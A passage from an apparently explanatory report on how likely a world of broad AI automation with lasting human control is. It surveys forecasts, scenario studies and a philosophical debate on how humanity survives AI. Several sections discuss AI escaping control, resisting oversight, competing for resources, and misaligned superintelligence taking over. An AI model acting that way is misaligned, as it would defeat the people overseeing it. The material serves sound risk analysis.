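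The critics' reply depends heavily on timing. Voters could raise the tax on capital most easily while wages were still near 60 per cent of income and the owners of AI had less money to spend on opposing it. For a similar reason, *Position* recommends that governments start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

Shared ownership would give people an income that didn't depend on each year's budget. Altman's plan to give every citizen shares in large companies would do this, as would a national fund like Norway's. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that distributing money may not be enough, because a later government could withhold it. It also suggests giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, so that only that citizen could activate that portion or rent it out. Citizens who objected to a government's plans could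 then refuse to activate their portion, much as workers can now refuse to work.

Such a refusal would also share the weaknesses of a strike. Someone who lived on the rent from their key couldn't hold out for long without savings. The refusal would also work only if the government respected the keys, and a government that controlled the data centres and an automated police force might override them.

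## How likely do forecasters think the outcome is, and how long could it last?

Few forecasting questions cover all of the intermediate outcome. The closest is the Metaculus question on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Forecasters give Futurama and AI-Dystopia a combined probability of about 56 per cent, but the question doesn't cover how long either world would last.

Most other forecasts address only one condition. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are mainly evidence about broad automation, while forecasts of a deadly event caused by AI are evidence about offensive capability and control. Forecasters pay less attention to whether AI would stay at that level. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on what would follow if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, including whether AI progress would become more than three times as fast. The survey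 included only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record).

Such answers can be multiplied together only if the conditions are independent. Suppose each of the four conditions had a 70 per cent chance. The chance of all four would be 24 per cent if they were independent, but as high as 70 per cent if they always held or failed together.

### Scenarios

Scenario studies combine the conditions, but they describe how a future could unfold without estimating its probability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, two of which resemble the intermediate outcome. In both, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and stays fairly secure. In Augmented Growth, people still take part in most tasks, and international standards help keep AI systems safe. In Transformation Economy, AI does most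 tasks without people, many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

Both futures depend on progress continuing at roughly its recent pace. If it speeds up sharply, the result is Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and developers neglect safety to compete. The study stops at 2030, so it can't show how long the two favourable futures would last. It allows for one future turning into another, so Transformation Economy could be a stage on the way to Take-Off.

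The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers the period to 2029. In its Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, partly because developers run out of good training data. In one ending, AI remains a popular tool that helps people with their jobs but doesn't take over most of them. In the other, a huge training run succeeds after all. Another company publishes a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small firms and local governments. The scenario's timing is already wrong, since AI was still improving quickly in November 2026.

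Another of the centre's scenarios, Big AI, comes closer to broad automation. AI agents carry out long, complicated jobs in many industries, but they make enough mistakes that people still have to supervise them. The threat to this version of the intermediate outcome is the power of the companies that own the AI. In one ending, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

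*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) gives the fullest picture of a world that reaches the intermediate level and stays there. In it, AI can do most office jobs by spring 2027, and humanoid robots can do nearly all physical work by the end of 2028. A year later, reported unemployment reaches 25 per cent and the American government is paying every adult $1,000 a month. In 2035 a third of Americans still have jobs in name, but perhaps only a fifth of those people do any real work.

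In this world, AI stays at about the same level because making it much cleverer would take too much computing power. The best AI is good enough for most jobs but struggles with AI research, and about 4 per cent of people are still cleverer than it. Nobody has solved alignment, but no AI is capable enough to take over. Terrorists can't get AI to design a really deadly plague, and AI is good enough at programming to defend against cyberattacks. The American government's nuclear weapons and stealth fighters discourage the heads of AI companies from using force.

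Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues attribute this partly to "extraordinary luck", and they expect to be wrong about much of their scenario. So far, AI has spread more slowly through ordinary jobs, and faster into AI research, than this route to a stable outcome requires. In the scenario, hiring for office work has fallen by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement that August. The scenario also has AI research resisting automation in 2027, but by Anthropic's own rating, Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026.

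*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, describes a much faster route. In its scenario, AI speeds up research on its successors, and misaligned superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The world has almost no time to settle at the intermediate level. In an alternative ending, the leading developer slows down and regains control, but superintelligence still arrives.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December by their group, the AI Futures Project, put the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and a smaller part came from new evidence. A later date gives firms more time to automate other work first, which makes an intermediate stage more likely but is little help in estimating how long that stage would last.

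The British study's method deliberately gives unusual futures as much space as likely ones, so the intermediate outcome's appearance in two of the five futures does not mean it has a 40 per cent chance. For the original set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

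### Probabilities and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, while the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

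These dates are late partly because the institute's definition of AGI is strict. AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The AI in *A Medium Scenario* does most of the world's work but can't match the best researchers, so it would probably never qualify. Some people use much weaker definitions, such as human-level scores on particular tests, so two people who expect AGI in 2028 and 2050 may agree about what will happen to jobs.

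Broad automation could come well before AGI as the institute defines it, because it only requires AI to do a large share of the tasks in most occupations. It could also come later, because the institute's definition is based on what AI on the market can do, and businesses might take years to adopt it.

The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the century, like electricity, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They gave a 24 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Broad automation is consistent with any of these levels, whether or not humans stay in control.

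An earlier survey, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Experts predicted what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match. The average expert expects 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario, leaving 77 per cent for slow and moderate progress together. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance, but corrected the wording after a critic pointed out that they had answered a different question. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 per cent, by expecting some colleagues to see it differently.

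On control and offensive capability, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Yet in the survey a month earlier, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Many experts seem to expect serious harm without collapse, which is compatible with the intermediate outcome.

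The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The panel may be underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR announced that Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. If task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate AISI estimated, AI would go from Mythos Preview's level to eight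 hours in about six months.

That doesn't show that the date for AGI is wrong by a similar margin, since time horizons cover only software. There is also little reason to prefer one group of forecasters over another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters mostly forecast similar progress, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more. In 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a tournament it ran with 169 people in 2022, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. However, three-year forecasts are a weak test of judgement about 2050.

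### From yearly risk to duration

None of these forecasts covers how long the intermediate outcome would last, but anyone with a view about the yearly risk of it ending can estimate how likely it is to last a given time. If that risk is *h* every year, the chance that the outcome lasts *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The table gives examples, including two in which the risk changes by two percentage points a year for the first ten years and then stays constant.

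| Yearly risk of leaving the state | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% throughout | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% throughout | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| Rises from 2% to 20% | 73% | 31% | 3% |
| Falls from 20% to 2% | 42% | 31% | 25% |

The yearly risk has to include every way the outcome could end. AI might escape control, a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, an attack might wreck the economy, or voters might turn against automation. If each of these had an independent 2 per cent chance of happening every year, the outcome would have only about a 45 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

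The risk would probably rise if AI kept improving, because old safeguards may not work on new models and people would lose the skills to manage without AI. It might fall if capability stopped rising, since engineers could repair old software and learn how the existing systems fail. The two changing cases in the table have the same chance of reaching ten years because they have the same yearly risks in opposite order, but their prospects after that are very different. A world with falling risk is in most danger at the start, when it has the least experience, and becomes fairly secure if it gets through the first decade.

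Under a treaty that capped computing power, the risk might start low and rise as algorithms improved.

People would also be unsure what the yearly risk was. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. The state then has about a 51 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the average of the two cases. If it does last, they should be about 89 per cent confident that the risk was 1 per cent, because a state with the higher risk would probably have ended. Lasting ten years would therefore be good evidence of stability, unless the danger had been building up unnoticed.

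### Lasting for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look much further ahead. They ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years, and find four main ways: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. They count humanity as surviving if AI governs and people live fairly freely, but not if humanity nearly dies out or people can no longer make meaningful choices. Survival in this sense is therefore easier to achieve than the intermediate outcome, which also requires people to stay in control.

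In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories* objects that the usual reasons for expecting a plateau, such as a shortage of training data, might hold for decades but are unlikely to hold for millennia. It adds that AI might be dangerous even without superintelligence, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity through sheer numbers if they controlled much of the economy and its weapons. Broad automation could create such a population, so a plateau at that level might not protect anyone.

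Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that risk can also build up after AI capability has stopped rising. She compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually hold less cash and borrow from each other when they run short, so nothing seems wrong until a shock hits all of them. Organisations that rely on interconnected AI could become fragile in the same way. She suggests something like central banks' stress tests. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI caused extinction over centuries, they wouldn't call it a technical plateau. That keeps their definition consistent, but it means nobody could be sure a plateau was safe until long after it began.

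A ban on advanced AI could work for thousands of years only if it stayed in every major power's interest. A ban that allowed today's AI but not AGI would be hard to define, while a ban on all machine learning would give up most of AI's benefits. *AI Survival Stories* considers accidents one of the more promising ways to get a ban, because a disaster could convince governments of the danger and give them something specific to prohibit. But it acknowledges that no past disaster has held back a technology for a thousand years.

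Vredenburgh doubts that caution alone would produce a ban, because each new system adds only a little risk and none seems to be the one that goes too far. She also objects that a regulator who allowed accidents to win support for a ban would use the victims as a means to an end. Cappelen and colleagues say they want to make use of accidents that happen, not cause them.

Two other critics, Sterri and Skjelbred, suggest that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such protests have usually only delayed automation. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry, though some restrictions have lasted, such as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol. Unrest in America would also do little to change policy in China, and the more an economy relied on AI, the harder AI would be to remove.

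In the alignment case, AI becomes extremely powerful but has no reason to destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories* objects that companies will build AI to serve their own interests against those of other people, and that AI may resist human control or compete with people for resources. Even if AI left people alone, the risk would remain, because developers would go back to building AI they could use.

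In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc responds that conflict need not lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and most of them don't try to exterminate each other. Svarc adds that wanting some power doesn't mean wanting as much as possible. A father, for example, needs resources to look after his children, but more power isn't always worth what he would have to give up for it. Cappelen and colleagues largely accept this and say they never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. But they point out that even conflict between countries carries a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years.

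**Oversight** is the closest of the four to lasting human control. In this scenario, people can reliably detect and disable dangerous AI, however capable it becomes. *AI Survival Stories* objects that most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks add up. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent leaves a 99 per cent chance of surviving a decade but only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities would still outpace them at times.

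Making AI perfectly safe could also weaken human control, because developers would then be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power. OpenAI resisted such a temptation when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but for oversight to last millennia, every developer would have to resist every time.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points out that well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones even if people could not. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way for humanity to survive. They suggest that many AI systems with different goals might bargain and leave humanity a share of the world's resources, whereas a single misaligned system could take everything. The bargain might fail if the systems fought, or if making AI safe also made it weaker. Even a successful bargain might not preserve the intermediate outcome, since people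 would depend on AI systems they couldn't overrule.

To estimate the chance of destruction, *AI Survival Stories* multiplies the chances that each of the original four ways to survive fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The result is about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, and 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Dung notes that overlooking any way to survive makes the estimate too high. Cappelen and colleagues agree that it is an upper bound, though they doubt it is far off. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) questions the method more broadly, distinguishing risks that people can estimate from uncertainty that they can't.

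The 6.25 per cent figure also fits poorly with the argument that small risks add up. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, it would mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 46,000, far lower than anyone could expect from fallible supervisors and off switches. The figure makes more sense if the yearly risk starts high and then falls almost to zero. Otherwise, by the paper's own reasoning, a 50 per cent chance that oversight works for thousands of years is much too high.
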